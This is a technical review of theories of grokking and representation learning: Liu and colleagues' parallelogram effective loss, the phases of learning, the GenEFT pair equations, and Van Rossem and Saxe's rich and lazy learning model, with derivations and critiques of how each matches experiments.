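$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\ell_0}{Z_0},\qquad \ell_0=\frac{1}{|P_0(D)|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P_0(D)}\bigl|\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j-\mathbf{E}_m-\mathbf{E}_n\bigr|^2,\qquad Z_0=\sum_k|\mathbf{E}_k|^2.$$

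The set $P_0(D)$ contains every combination of two pairs in the training set $D$ that have the same sum. The numerator is the average squared amount by which the embeddings in each combination fail to form a parallelogram. Without the denominator, shrinking the embeddings to zero would reduce the loss.

The attraction between pairs with equal sums has a motivation in a simple case. Let the decoder be linear, $A\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is the sum of two embeddings, and treat $\mathbf{r}$ as a point that gradient descent can move directly, with learning rate $\eta_x$. For two such points with the same target, the target cancels from the difference:

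$$\frac{d(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}')}{dt}=-\eta_x A^{\top}A\,(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}').$$

Liu and colleagues then let the decoder's learning rate go to zero and take $A^{\top}A\approx I$, as for standard random weights. Under these assumptions, the two points attract each other with a force proportional to their distance. This derivation freezes the decoder at its random start, but the argument for parallelograms needed a fully trained decoder. The resulting loss also has no term that pushes apart pairs with different sums, which a real decoder must distinguish.

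Differentiating the quotient gives two terms:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{E}_i}{dt}=-\frac{1}{Z_0}\frac{\partial\ell_0}{\partial\mathbf{E}_i}+\frac{2\ell_0}{Z_0^2}\,\mathbf{E}_i.$$

The second term exactly balances the shrinkage that the first one causes. Because $\ell_0$ is quadratic, $\sum_i\mathbf{E}_i\cdot\partial\ell_0/\partial\mathbf{E}_i=2\ell_0$, and so

$$\frac{dZ_0}{dt}=2\sum_i\mathbf{E}_i\cdot\frac{d\mathbf{E}_i}{dt}=-\frac{4\ell_0}{Z_0}+\frac{4\ell_0}{Z_0}=0.$$

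The total squared length $Z_0$ therefore never changes, so the embeddings cannot collapse. Liu and colleagues list the vector sum $\mathbf{C}=\sum_k\mathbf{E}_k$ as a second conserved quantity, but summing the flow over $i$ gives $d\mathbf{C}/dt=(2\ell_0/Z_0^2)\,\mathbf{C}$, so the sum stays constant only if it starts at zero. The standardised embeddings have mean zero, so this discrepancy does not affect the theory here.

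To obtain a solvable equation, they keep only the first term. Every dimension of the embedding space obeys the same equations, so one coordinate per number is enough. Collect these coordinates in a vector $\mathbf{R}$. Then

$$\frac{d\mathbf{R}}{dt}=-H\mathbf{R},\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z_0}\frac{\partial^2\ell_0}{\partial E_i\,\partial E_j}.$$

The matrix $H$ is constant, and its eigenvectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ are patterns of displacement that decay independently, each at the rate given by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ (unrelated to the weight-decay strength $\lambda$):

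$$\mathbf{R}(t)=\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{v}_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

Dropping the second term changes only the overall scale of the solution and leaves the proportions between the patterns the same. The omitted term is proportional to $\mathbf{R}$, so the full flow is this solution multiplied at each moment by whatever number keeps $Z_0$ fixed.

Two of the eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting all the numbers by the same amount or stretching an evenly spaced line leaves every parallelogram intact. If every other eigenvalue is positive, all other patterns decay relative to the line. The slowest decays at the rate $\lambda_3$, the third eigenvalue in increasing order, which Liu and colleagues call the grokking rate. With learning rate $\eta$, that pattern shrinks by a factor of $e$ in $1/(\lambda_3\eta)$ steps. If $\lambda_3$ is zero, some third pattern never decays, and the training data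 do not determine a line.

### The numbers 0 to 3

With $p=4$ there are ten pairs and three possible parallelograms, one for each sum that has two pairs:

$$E_0+E_2=2E_1,\qquad E_0+E_3=E_1+E_2,\qquad E_1+E_3=2E_2.$$

Suppose the training set contains only the sums 2 and 4, that is, the pairs $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$. The first equation puts the embedding of 1 halfway between those of 0 and 2, and the third puts the embedding of 2 halfway between those of 1 and 3. All four embeddings are then evenly spaced on a line. The middle equation, for the sum 3, follows from adding the other two, so it holds even though the training set contains no pair with that sum.

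To find the rate, we write the two conditions as coefficient vectors, $\mathbf{u}=(1,-2,1,0)$ and $\mathbf{w}=(0,1,-2,1)$. If each parallelogram counts once, $\ell_0=\tfrac12[(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{R})^2+(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R})^2]$ and $H=(\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^{\top}+\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^{\top})/Z_0$. Each vector has squared length 6, and their dot product is $-4$, so the non-zero eigenvalues are $(6\pm4)/Z_0$. The smaller is $\lambda_3=2/Z_0$. Its eigenvector is $(1,-1,-1,1)$, in which the embeddings of 0 and 3 move one way while those of 1 and 2 move the other.

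The pairs $(0,3)$ and $(1,2)$ penalise only this pattern. Adding them to the training set changes the non-zero eigenvalues to $4/Z_0$ and $20/(3Z_0)$, so the slowest pattern decays twice as fast, although the final arrangement is the same.

| Sums in the training set | Training pairs | Independent equations | Grokking rate $\lambda_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 2 | $2/Z_0$ |
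| 2, 3 and 4 | 6 | 2 | $4/Z_0$ |

With unit variance in one dimension, $Z_0=4$. At a learning rate of 0.001, the slowest pattern takes about 6,000 steps to shrink to 5% of its starting size with the four pairs, and about 3,000 with the six. The pairs with sum 3 are not enough on their own to force the embeddings into an evenly spaced line. For example, embeddings at positions 0, 1, 4 and 5 satisfy the one equation these pairs give, since $0+5=1+4$, but the embedding of 1 is not midway between those of 0 and 2.

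A network whose embeddings form a perfect line can still get some sums wrong. The network trained on the sums 2 and 4 has an RQI of 1, but no training example shows it the target for 0, 1, 3, 5 or 6, so it can answer only the four pairs it trained on. If we add the pair $(0,3)$ to the training set, it also gets $(1,2)$ right. Liu and colleagues write that a unique line would give perfect generalisation, but this holds only if every sum occurs in the training set.

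An ideal model trained on the six pairs with sums 2, 3 and 4 would always end with the embeddings on the line, but real networks produced every possible arrangement, including some with fewer parallelograms or none. The arrangements were better when the learning rate was 0.01 for the embeddings and 0.001 for the decoder than when the rates were swapped. The effective theory gives the same prediction for both settings, apart from the overall speed.

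### Tests on ten numbers

The main quantitative tests use $p=10$. Liu and colleagues calculated how often the equations leave the line as the only solution for random training sets of each size. This probability rises sharply near a training fraction of 0.4, or 22 of the 55 pairs. They then trained networks, recorded the number of steps until the RQI passed 0.95, and found a transition at the same fraction.

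A rough count explains the threshold of 0.4. Ten positions have eight degrees of freedom apart from shifting and stretching, so the data must supply eight independent equations. A sum with $n$ training pairs supplies $n-1$ equations. On average, 22 random pairs cover 13.7 different sums and supply 8.3 equations. The threshold is therefore a property of the addition table, and any training process that makes pairs with equal sums coincide would have the same one. The agreement at 0.4 is good evidence for parallelograms, but it is little evidence that the embeddings follow the gradient of $\ell_{\text{eff}}$.

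The embeddings' path and timing test the effective loss itself, and here the theory matches trained networks less closely. With one-dimensional embeddings, the trajectories of the ten numbers in the theory and in a trained network agree qualitatively, and both take about $3/(\lambda_3\eta)$ steps to reach the line. Above the threshold, $\lambda_3$ grows on average with the training fraction, so the theory predicts faster generalisation with more data. Trained networks do generalise faster with more data, but not in the predicted number of steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to the missing decoder and to differences between the effective loss and the real one. Trained networks also usually formed far fewer parallelograms than the training data implied, even with settings chosen to help the embeddings.

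The threshold does not carry over simply to larger tables. By the same count, ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 96 would need roughly 210 of its 4,753 pairs, about 4.5%, but real networks can fail with many more. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. The network grokked when trained on a random half of the table. They then kept the training set size and all other settings the same, but drew the split so that $a+b$ and $b+a$ always fell on the same side. Validation accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different seeds and splits. When they reduced the share of mirror pairs on the same side from 100% towards 70%, grokking gradually came back.

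Tian and colleagues conclude that a critical training size is an incomplete explanation, and that the training set must carry enough "effective information" about the task. The theory of parallelograms is partly consistent with this. In the example with 0 to 3, whether four pairs determine the line depends on which four they are. In the theory, mirror images also count as a single example. By that measure the random split covers about 75% of the table and the symmetric one 50%, so the two training sets are not the same size. About half of the held-out entries in the random split are also mirror images of training entries, which a network can answer once it treats the two inputs alike. But 50% is still far more than an ideal model would need. For this transformer, the equations in the data give at best a lower limit on the training data required.

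### Four phases of learning

A theory without a decoder cannot predict how soon the network fits its training examples, so it cannot predict whether generalisation comes late. Liu and colleagues studied this delay experimentally by sorting training runs into four phases, using a threshold of 90% accuracy and a limit of 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Fits training data | Generalises | Delay between the two |
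|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

The network was trained on 45 pairs for addition with $p=10$ and tested on the other 10. The embeddings and the decoder had separate optimisers, with learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, and weight decay applied only to the decoder. With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the network memorised the training pairs. With a very slow decoder and fast embeddings, it eventually generalised, but the slow decoder delayed this. Comprehension, meaning generalisation without that delay, required the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, though not too much faster.

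In a second set of runs, Liu and colleagues fixed the learning rate of the embeddings at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. All four phases appeared for addition, posed as either regression or classification, and for the permutations of three objects. When the decoder's learning rate was high, the network memorised the training data if weight decay was weak and could not fit even that data if it was strong. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, and they concluded that it is a sign of badly tuned settings. Large batches and small initial embeddings favoured comprehension, whereas weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

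They describe these results as a competition in which the embeddings behave like particles that attract one another and the decoder acts as an environment that exerts external forces on them. The theory has no formula for the boundaries between the phases, because $\lambda_3$ depends only on the training pairs and the scale of the embeddings. Van Rossem and Saxe later derived a competition between encoder and decoder from equations, and other researchers have simulated embeddings as particles with explicit forces.

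In *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*, Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) tried to reproduce the phases and examined how much these depend on the choice of data and starting weights. The grokking phase does not always lie between memorisation and comprehension. Tian and colleagues repeated the sweep over learning rate and weight decay with a whole transformer that learned $x^y$ modulo 1997, gradually enlarging the range of operands. As the range grew, memorisation disappeared and comprehension became more common, but no run met their criteria for grokking.

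The largest recent sweeps also apply the learning rate and weight decay to the whole network. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (*A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, 2026) trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of the two. When weight decay was weak, the boundary between memorisation and grokking lay where the learning rate was inversely proportional to the weight decay. The step at which test accuracy began to rise was inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and weight decay. A sweep of 1,890 transformers gave the same pattern.

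The effective loss of Liu and colleagues has the same dependence on the learning rate but contains no weight decay, which is central to the explanation of Pracher and colleagues. In a real network, only output error and weight decay move the embeddings. If the fit were perfect, the outputs would not move the embeddings, however disordered they were, but $\ell_{\text{eff}}$ would still pull equal sums together at full strength. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the small remaining error slowly reshapes the features. The timing alone does not prove this account because, as they point out, linear models with fixed features can show the same inverse scaling.

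### A transformer and handwritten digits

For modular addition with $p=53$, Liu and colleagues used the transformer whose embeddings formed a circle, which had 256 embedding dimensions. It grokked when the embeddings and the rest of the network shared the same optimiser settings. Weight decay on the decoder alone made it generalise much earlier. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the decoder during training, cut the time to generalise to below 1,000 steps and removed the delay. Restricting the decoder therefore helped, as the picture of competition suggests. Weight decay had not helped in this way in the toy model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the transformer's much larger number of embedding dimensions, but they did not test this.

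They also measured how many dimensions the embeddings effectively occupy across 100 runs. The number rose until the network generalised, then dropped steeply. This is consistent with the network discovering a simple structure, but it does not test the effective loss, because they did not calculate a grokking rate for the transformer.

*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) studies the angles between embedding vectors. Diagonal stripes begin to appear in the table of similarities after 300 epochs, when training accuracy peaks, and sharpen as test accuracy starts to rise. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tracks the critical dimension, a different measure of the representation, in six combinations of task and model and finds that it decreases gradually throughout training. A sum of decaying exponentials would produce this kind of gradual change, even when accuracy jumps.

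Liu and colleagues produced grokking outside arithmetic, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, by cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the starting weights of a three-layer network. The network fitted its training images quickly, but its accuracy on new images improved much later. They treated the last layer as the decoder and varied its learning rate and the network's weight decay. The usual phases appeared, although they had to lower the accuracy threshold for generalisation to 60%. Enough regularisation removed the delay. However, the delay required unusual settings, and images have no parallelograms to check the theory against.

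### Circles, pizza slices and distance

The theory explains why ordinary addition leads to a line. It does not explain the circle that networks form for modular addition, and a short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how completely it fails there. Take the full table modulo $p$, count $a+b$ and $b+a$ separately, and centre the embeddings so that they sum to zero. For any given answer, each number occurs once in first place and once in second place, so the $p$ vectors $\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b$ with that answer average to zero. The mean squared distance between two of them, drawn at random, is then twice their mean squared length. Averaged over all answers, this gives

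$$\ell_0=\frac{2}{p^2}\sum_{a,b}|\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b|^2=\frac{4Z_0}{p},\qquad \ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{4}{p}.$$

The loss has the same value whether the embeddings form a circle, a line or a random cloud. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so in the theory the embeddings would never move. (For odd $p$, counting each pair once changes the constant but not the conclusion.) If some entries are missing from the table, some arrangements have a lower loss than others, but which ones depends on which entries are missing.

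The difficulty comes from measuring straight-line distance between vector sums. On a circle of radius 1 with $p=11$, the sums for $5+9$ and $6+8$ point in the same direction but lie 0.85 apart, so the four embeddings do not form a parallelogram. The sum for $1+2$, which has the same answer modulo 11, is 2.75 away from the sum for $5+9$, on the other side of the centre. The sum for $5+10$ has a different answer but is only 0.56 away from the sum for $5+9$. Pulling together the sums with equal answers would therefore destroy the circle.

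A decoder can still read the answer from the line through the centre that the pairs with that answer share. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, it divided the plane into wedges around such lines, like the slices of a pizza. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes this way of adding in transformers. The network averages the two embeddings and determines which pair of opposite slices the result falls in, which requires little more than an absolute value, an easy operation for common network layers. With $w=2\pi k/p$ for a circle of frequency $k$, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for a candidate answer $c$ as

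$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The second factor is largest for the correct answer. The first depends only on $a-b$ and changes how far that answer scores above the others. For $5+10$ modulo 11, where the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the first factor is only 0.14.

Liu and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest a broader definition of a parallelogram, using a distance set by the decoder. Two points in the same slice would then count as close even if the ordinary distance between them is large. That would allow circles, and it would no longer require the decoder to be injective in the ordinary sense. But this distance changes whenever the decoder changes, so the equation for the embeddings would again contain the decoder parameters that the theory had eliminated.

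## Two data points and a decoder that is locally linear

The effective loss of Liu and colleagues has no decoder, so it cannot describe how the decoder's own learning changes the forces on the embeddings. A decoder can stay in the equations if its description is short enough. When two internal vectors lie close together, any smooth decoder $D$ is nearly linear in the region between them. Write $\mathbf{m}$ for their midpoint and $\mathbf{r}$ for half their separation. Then

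$$D(\mathbf{m}\pm\mathbf{r})\approx D(\mathbf{m})\pm A\mathbf{r},$$

where the matrix $A$ holds the slope of each output in each direction at $\mathbf{m}$. The error in each output is of order $|\mathbf{r}|^2$. The second-order terms are the same at both points, so the error in the difference between the two outputs is only of order $|\mathbf{r}|^3$. One small matrix thus replaces thousands of decoder weights, however many layers they form.

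This describes the decoder at one moment, but a theory of training also needs a rule for how $A$ changes. In a real network, $A$ changes because gradient descent changes the weights, partly in response to training examples unrelated to the two points. The theories below apply gradient descent to $A$ itself, as if its entries were the parameters.

### Merging points or a flat decoder

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, consider two points that ought to end up in the same place, such as the embeddings of 4 and 7 in a network that learns whether two numbers are equal modulo 3. Both points have the same target $\mathbf{y}$, and near them the decoder computes $A\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$. The loss for the pair is

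$$\ell=\tfrac12|A\mathbf{x}_1+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{y}|^2+\tfrac12|A\mathbf{x}_2+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{y}|^2.$$

The decoder learns at rate $\eta_A$ and the points move at rate $\eta_x$. With the midpoint at the origin, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-2\eta_A\,A\,\mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top},\qquad \frac{d\mathbf{r}}{dt}=-\eta_x\,A^{\top}A\,\mathbf{r}.$$

(The midpoint stays at the origin if $\mathbf{b}$ already equals $\mathbf{y}$. Until then, the error in $\mathbf{b}$ pushes both points the same way.)

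The second equation is the attraction that Liu and colleagues derived with a frozen decoder, in which the points behave like the ends of a spring. Under the first equation, the spring weakens as it pulls. The outputs for the two points differ by $2A\mathbf{r}$, and training can remove this difference by bringing the points together or by making the decoder insensitive to the direction of $\mathbf{r}$. Both happen at once, and each slows the other.

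If $\mathbf{r}$ keeps its direction, two numbers describe the pair: $c$, the length of $\mathbf{r}$, and $a_2$, the factor by which $A$ stretches a vector in that direction. They obey

$$\frac{da_2}{dt}=-2\eta_A\,c^2a_2,\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=-\eta_x\,a_2^2\,c,$$

and the quantity

$$C=\frac{a_2^2}{2\eta_A}-\frac{c^2}{\eta_x}$$

never changes, because the two terms of its derivative are $-2a_2^2c^2$ and $+2a_2^2c^2$. It is the counterpart of $a^2-b^2$ in the two-number network, with the learning rates included. Training stops when $a_2$ or $c$ reaches zero, and the sign of $C$ decides which. If $C$ is positive, the points merge and $a_2^2$ ends at $2\eta_AC$. If $C$ is negative, the decoder becomes flat between the points while they are still apart, with $c^2=-\eta_xC$.

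If $a_2=c=1$ at the start and $\eta_A=1$, then $C=\tfrac12-1/\eta_x$. With $\eta_x=4$, $C$ is $\tfrac14$, and the points merge while $a_2$ falls to 0.71. With $\eta_x=1$, $C$ is $-\tfrac12$, and the half-separation $c$ stops shrinking at 0.71. The boundary between these outcomes is $\eta_x=2$, where $c=1/\sqrt{1+4t}$. The points then approach each other slowly, and at $t=100$ their separation is still 5% of its starting value.

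Baek and colleagues present the two-number solution as general, but $\mathbf{r}$ keeps its direction only if $A^{\top}A\mathbf{r}$ is parallel to $\mathbf{r}$ at the start. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the rule for other starts. The conserved quantity is then a matrix,

$$M=\frac{A^{\top}A}{2\eta_A}-\frac{\mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}}{\eta_x},$$

and the points merge exactly when $M$ has no negative eigenvalue. At the end of training $A\mathbf{r}=0$, so any remaining separation gives $M$ a negative eigenvalue, and without a separation $M$ cannot have one. The decoder must therefore respond strongly enough in every direction along which the points differ. Suppose it has one output, so that $A$ is a single row. Unless that row starts out parallel to $\mathbf{r}$, the points never merge completely, whatever the learning rates. They end up side by side in a direction to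 which the decoder does not respond.

Merging helps a network generalise in the same way a parallelogram does. If the embeddings of 4 and 7 coincide and the network has learned that 4 and 10 are equal modulo 3, it gives the same answer for 7 and 10. Baek and colleagues therefore treat merging as generalisation and the other outcome as memorisation. This is an extra assumption, since the equations contain no held-out examples and the pair reaches zero loss either way.

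If $a_2$ and $c$ start as normally distributed random numbers with spreads $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$, the probability that a pair merges is

$$p=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_c}\sqrt{\frac{\eta_x}{2\eta_A}}\right).$$

With equal spreads this is 39% at equal learning rates and 91% when the embeddings learn a hundred times as fast as the decoder.

### Relations among thirty elements

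To test the theory, Baek and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a relation holds between two of 30 elements. The relations were equality modulo 3, equality modulo 5, "greater than", and being in opposite groups when the elements are split into two (a complete bipartite graph). The 30 elements give 900 ordered pairs for each relation. By default, the embeddings had two dimensions, training used no weight decay, and a decoder with tanh units took the two concatenated embeddings and returned a probability.

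For three of the relations, the group varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder and classified the runs using Liu and colleagues' accuracy criteria. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between generalisation and memorisation was in a similar position for all three. The theory predicts that the boundary does not depend on the task, because $p$ depends only on the learning rates and the starting values.

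The paper reports the slope of the boundary inconsistently. The formula contains only the ratio $\eta_x/\eta_A$, so raising both rates tenfold should change nothing, and the boundary should be a line of slope 1. The caption of the diagrams gives this slope, but the main text gives $-1$ and adds a rule of thumb that the product of the two rates must stay below about $10^{-7}$. Under that rule, faster embeddings would make generalisation harder, which is the opposite of what the sign of $C$ implies. The diagrams therefore support the theory only if the caption is correct.

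Even then, the theory does not determine where the line should lie, because that depends on how large $p$ must be for a network to generalise, and the equations do not fix this threshold. The equations give no boundary between prompt and delayed generalisation either, so the theory does not predict the grokking that appears in the diagrams. It also does not explain why "greater than" has the same boundary as the other relations. The theory is about points that should coincide, but under "greater than" no two numbers have the same answers with every partner, so a network that learns the relation perfectly has to keep all 30 embeddings apart, ideally in order along a line.

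The theory contains no weight decay. Consistent with this, the decoder's weight decay did not move the boundary between memorisation and generalisation in another set of diagrams, where the embeddings' learning rate was fixed at $10^{-5}$. Pracher and colleagues trained on modular addition with weight decay on the whole network, and found a boundary that did depend on weight decay. The theory's agreement with experiment may therefore be specific to these tasks or to decaying the decoder alone.

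The remaining experiments examine two assumptions of the pair equations, that the decoder is suitably complex and that there is enough data. Accuracy on new pairs was highest at an intermediate decoder depth. A decoder that was too simple could not use even good embeddings, and one that was too complex could fit random ones. In both cases the embeddings received no useful gradient. Baek and colleagues estimated how much data is needed by counting bits. Assigning 30 elements to three classes takes $30\log_2 3\approx48$ bits, and putting them in order takes about 108. Since each example supplies at most one bit, a network needs at least that many examples. Accuracy rose at roughly this number of examples, though somewhat above it. The gap was smaller when the decoder had the right structure built in, for instance when the decoder for equality modulo 3 received only the squared difference of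 the two embeddings.

### Two arbitrary smooth maps

Different networks often learn similar representations. Simon and colleagues review evidence that this holds across random initialisations, widths and architectures, and that the similarity grows with model size and performance. They find this encouraging for theory, because behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on the features they share. Van Rossem and Saxe base their model of an arbitrary smooth encoder and decoder on that premise.

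Unlike the model of Baek and colleagues, theirs allows the two data points to have different targets and linearises the encoder too, so the distance between the inputs matters. If $D_h$ and $D_y$ are the slopes of the encoder and decoder, the internal vectors of two inputs $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_2$ differ by $D_h(\mathbf{x}_2-\mathbf{x}_1)$, and their predicted outputs differ by $\mathbf{q}=D_yD_h(\mathbf{x}_2-\mathbf{x}_1)$. As before, the effective learning rates are $1/\tau_h$ for $D_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ for $D_y$. They point out that gradient descent on these slopes gives the equations of a two-layer linear network with a separate learning rate for each layer. The model applies these equations locally, to one pair of data points in a network of any depth.

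Three numbers suffice if the internal vectors move only towards or away from each other:

- $H$, the squared distance between the two internal vectors;
- $P=|\mathbf{q}|^2$, the squared distance between the two predicted outputs;
- $w=P-\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{y}_2-\mathbf{y}_1)$, which compares the predicted difference with the difference between the targets.

With $\Delta_x$ for the distance between the inputs and $\Delta_y$ for the distance between the targets, they obey

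$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\frac{\Delta_x^2}{\tau_h}\,w,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=-w\left(\frac{H}{\tau_y}+\frac{\Delta_x^2}{\tau_h}\frac{P}{H}\right),$$

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\frac{H}{2\tau_y}\left(3w-P+\Delta_y^2\right)-\frac{\Delta_x^2}{2\tau_h}\frac{(P+w)\,w}{H}.$$

If the predicted difference points in the right direction but is too small, $w$ is negative and the internal vectors move apart. If the predicted difference is too large or points the wrong way, $w$ is positive and the vectors move toward each other. Two points with the same target have $w=P$, which is never negative, so their vectors always attract.

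Van Rossem and Saxe explain the attraction by the decoder's continuity. If two points have the same target and the decoder already gives the right output for one of them, training can correct the other by changing the decoder at its location or by moving its internal vector towards the first point's. By the same reasoning, points with different targets move apart, because a continuous decoder cannot give two different outputs at one place.

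### Small and large starting weights

Dividing $P$ by $H$ gives the squared factor by which the decoder stretches the difference between the two internal vectors. Its derivative is $-w/\tau_y$, a fixed multiple of $dH/dt$, so

$$H-\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}\Delta_x^2\,\frac{P}{H}$$

keeps its starting value, which the paper calls $A_{\text{high}}$. This is $C$ again, with the opposite sign and different constants. Once the pair fits its targets, $P=\Delta_y^2$. Substituting this gives a quadratic equation for $H$, whose positive solution is the final squared distance:

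$$H_\infty=\tfrac12A_{\text{high}}+\sqrt{\tfrac14A_{\text{high}}^2+A_{\text{low}}^2},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\,\Delta_x\Delta_y.$$

With small starting weights, $A_{\text{high}}$ is close to zero and $H_\infty$ is close to $A_{\text{low}}$, so the final distance depends on the data rather than the random starting weights. Points with different targets end up farther apart the more their inputs and targets differ, and points with the same target merge. Researchers call this "rich" learning. In the equations, it starts slowly because every term on the right-hand sides is small at first, so the loss stays on a plateau before it falls.

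In the model, the loss decays exponentially from the start when the starting weights are large. According to the paper, the distance then converges to $A_{\text{high}}$, which depends on the inputs and the random initialisation but not on the targets. This is the "lazy" regime, in which the decoder can fit each point separately without the internal vectors reorganising.

The statement about $A_{\text{high}}$ holds only if $A_{\text{high}}$ is positive. It is the difference between a term for the starting distance and a term for the decoder's starting stretch, and with large weights either term can be larger. The following values come from the formula, with equal effective learning rates, $\Delta_x=0.5$, and $\Delta_y$ equal to 1 or 0.

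| $A_{\text{high}}$ | Final squared distance, different targets | Final squared distance, same target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.06 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the last row, the decoder starts with a strong response and the internal vectors start close together. The weights are not small, yet points with the same target merge, as they do in the equations of Baek and colleagues when $C$ is positive. In both theories, the initial balance between encoder and decoder matters as well as the overall scale of the weights.

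### Tests on deep networks

The main experiments used two training examples, with inputs $-1$ and $-0.5$ and targets 0.6 and 1.6. The standard network had 20 fully connected layers of 500 units with leaky ReLU activations (which pass positive values unchanged and shrink negative ones). Van Rossem and Saxe recorded $H$, $P$ and $w$ at the layer halfway through and fitted the two effective learning rates to the curves. They repeated this with convolutions, skip connections, dropout, layers of 50 units, only two hidden layers, and five other choices of activation, including none. The theory matched all three curves quite well in every case. They had chosen the starting scale of the weights separately for each architecture to produce rich learning, so these experiments tested the theory only in that regime.

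The match also depends on the layer, since the theory is accurate only in the second half of the standard network's layers. At the start of training, each layer shrinks small differences, so the two internal vectors begin close together only after many layers. In the accurate half, the encoder's fitted learning rate rises with depth and the decoder's falls. Van Rossem and Saxe had expected this, because moving the dividing line deeper gives the encoder more parameters and the decoder fewer. The fitted constants therefore follow at least one property that the fit did not use, the number of parameters on each side of the line.

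The theory breaks down at very large starting weights. It also fits the curves poorly for networks trained with Adam, particularly early on, though it still predicts the final arrangement well. Many grokking experiments use AdamW, a close relative of Adam, so we shouldn't expect the equations to predict the timing in those experiments. The equations also don't include weight decay.

Van Rossem and Saxe also tested the pair model on XOR, a task with four points. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) have target 0, while (0,1) and (1,0) have target 1, so points with the same target lie farthest apart. Starting from small weights, the 20-layer network merged both same-target pairs, as predicted, and its distances matched the theory with effective learning rates carried over from the two-point experiments. A two-layer network can solve the task, but it merged only one pair. Its architecture restricts how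 the internal vectors can move, and the theory assumes no such restriction.

They also trained a five-layer tanh network on small images of a blurred spot, with an extra input that indicated whether to report the spot's horizontal or vertical position. With large starting weights, the internal vectors for each instruction kept the two-dimensional layout of the images. With small weights, the direction that did not matter for the task collapsed, leaving a line for each instruction. The formula predicts that the two lines should also merge, since every point on one has a partner with the same target on the other. The lines merged when the starting weights were even smaller.

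On MNIST, with a four-layer network trained on the full training set, the curves for an image of a 0 and an image of a 1 still resembled the theory qualitatively. The match was slightly worse for digits that look more alike. Van Rossem and Saxe also averaged the final distances between the first 100 images over 50 training runs and compared all pairs with the formula. The correlation was 0.703, but it fell to 0.512 when pairs showing the same digit were excluded. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about half of the variation with those pairs and about a quarter without them.

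Part of the correlation thus comes from predicting that images of the same digit end up close together, which most theories of classification would also predict. The formula treats each pair in isolation, so it can place A near B and B near C but A far from C. To reduce such contradictions for the comparison, the group replaced each predicted distance with a weighted combination of nearby ones, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

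### What two fitted constants can absorb

Because the theory has two adjustable constants and the three curves are smooth, a good fit could be misleading. Any network that fits the two examples must end with $P=\Delta_y^2$ and $w=0$, so two of the three final values would match even if the theory were wrong. Adjusting the ratio $\tau_y/\tau_h$ can then match the final value of $H$, and adjusting the overall size of the two rates can match when the curves rise. The fit therefore mainly tests the shapes of the curves and how they line up with one another.

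Van Rossem and Saxe checked this with a control. They altered the equations in four ways (adding a factor of two, squaring a term, removing a minus sign and removing a term) and fitted each version to the standard network by the same procedure. The squared error rose from 0.92 to between 2.99 and 16.61. Two free constants are evidently not enough to make any similar set of equations fit. But nobody would propose the altered versions as theories, so the control does not show that the original equations are better than a serious competitor, such as a model with a frozen decoder.

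The test of final distances with the constants held fixed is stronger, because the constants cannot be adjusted to compensate for an error in the theory. The group varied the input distance between 0.5 and 1.5 and the target distance between 0 and 1, on a grid of 25 combinations, and discarded runs that did not converge. According to the formula, $H_\infty$ grows in proportion to both distances at small weights, and the trained networks matched this across the architectures. This supports the theory's prediction of where a pair ends up. No comparable test exists for the path or the timing, where the constants came from the same kind of curves that they were then used to explain.

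### Extensions to more points

The 2024 paper reported no clear way to extend its theory to larger datasets. One workaround is to keep the pair of data points but let it represent many training examples. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, did this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal vector after each. The networks learned streaming parity, a task in which the correct output is 1 if the sequence so far contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Networks trained only on short sequences sometimes solved sequences of length 10,000.

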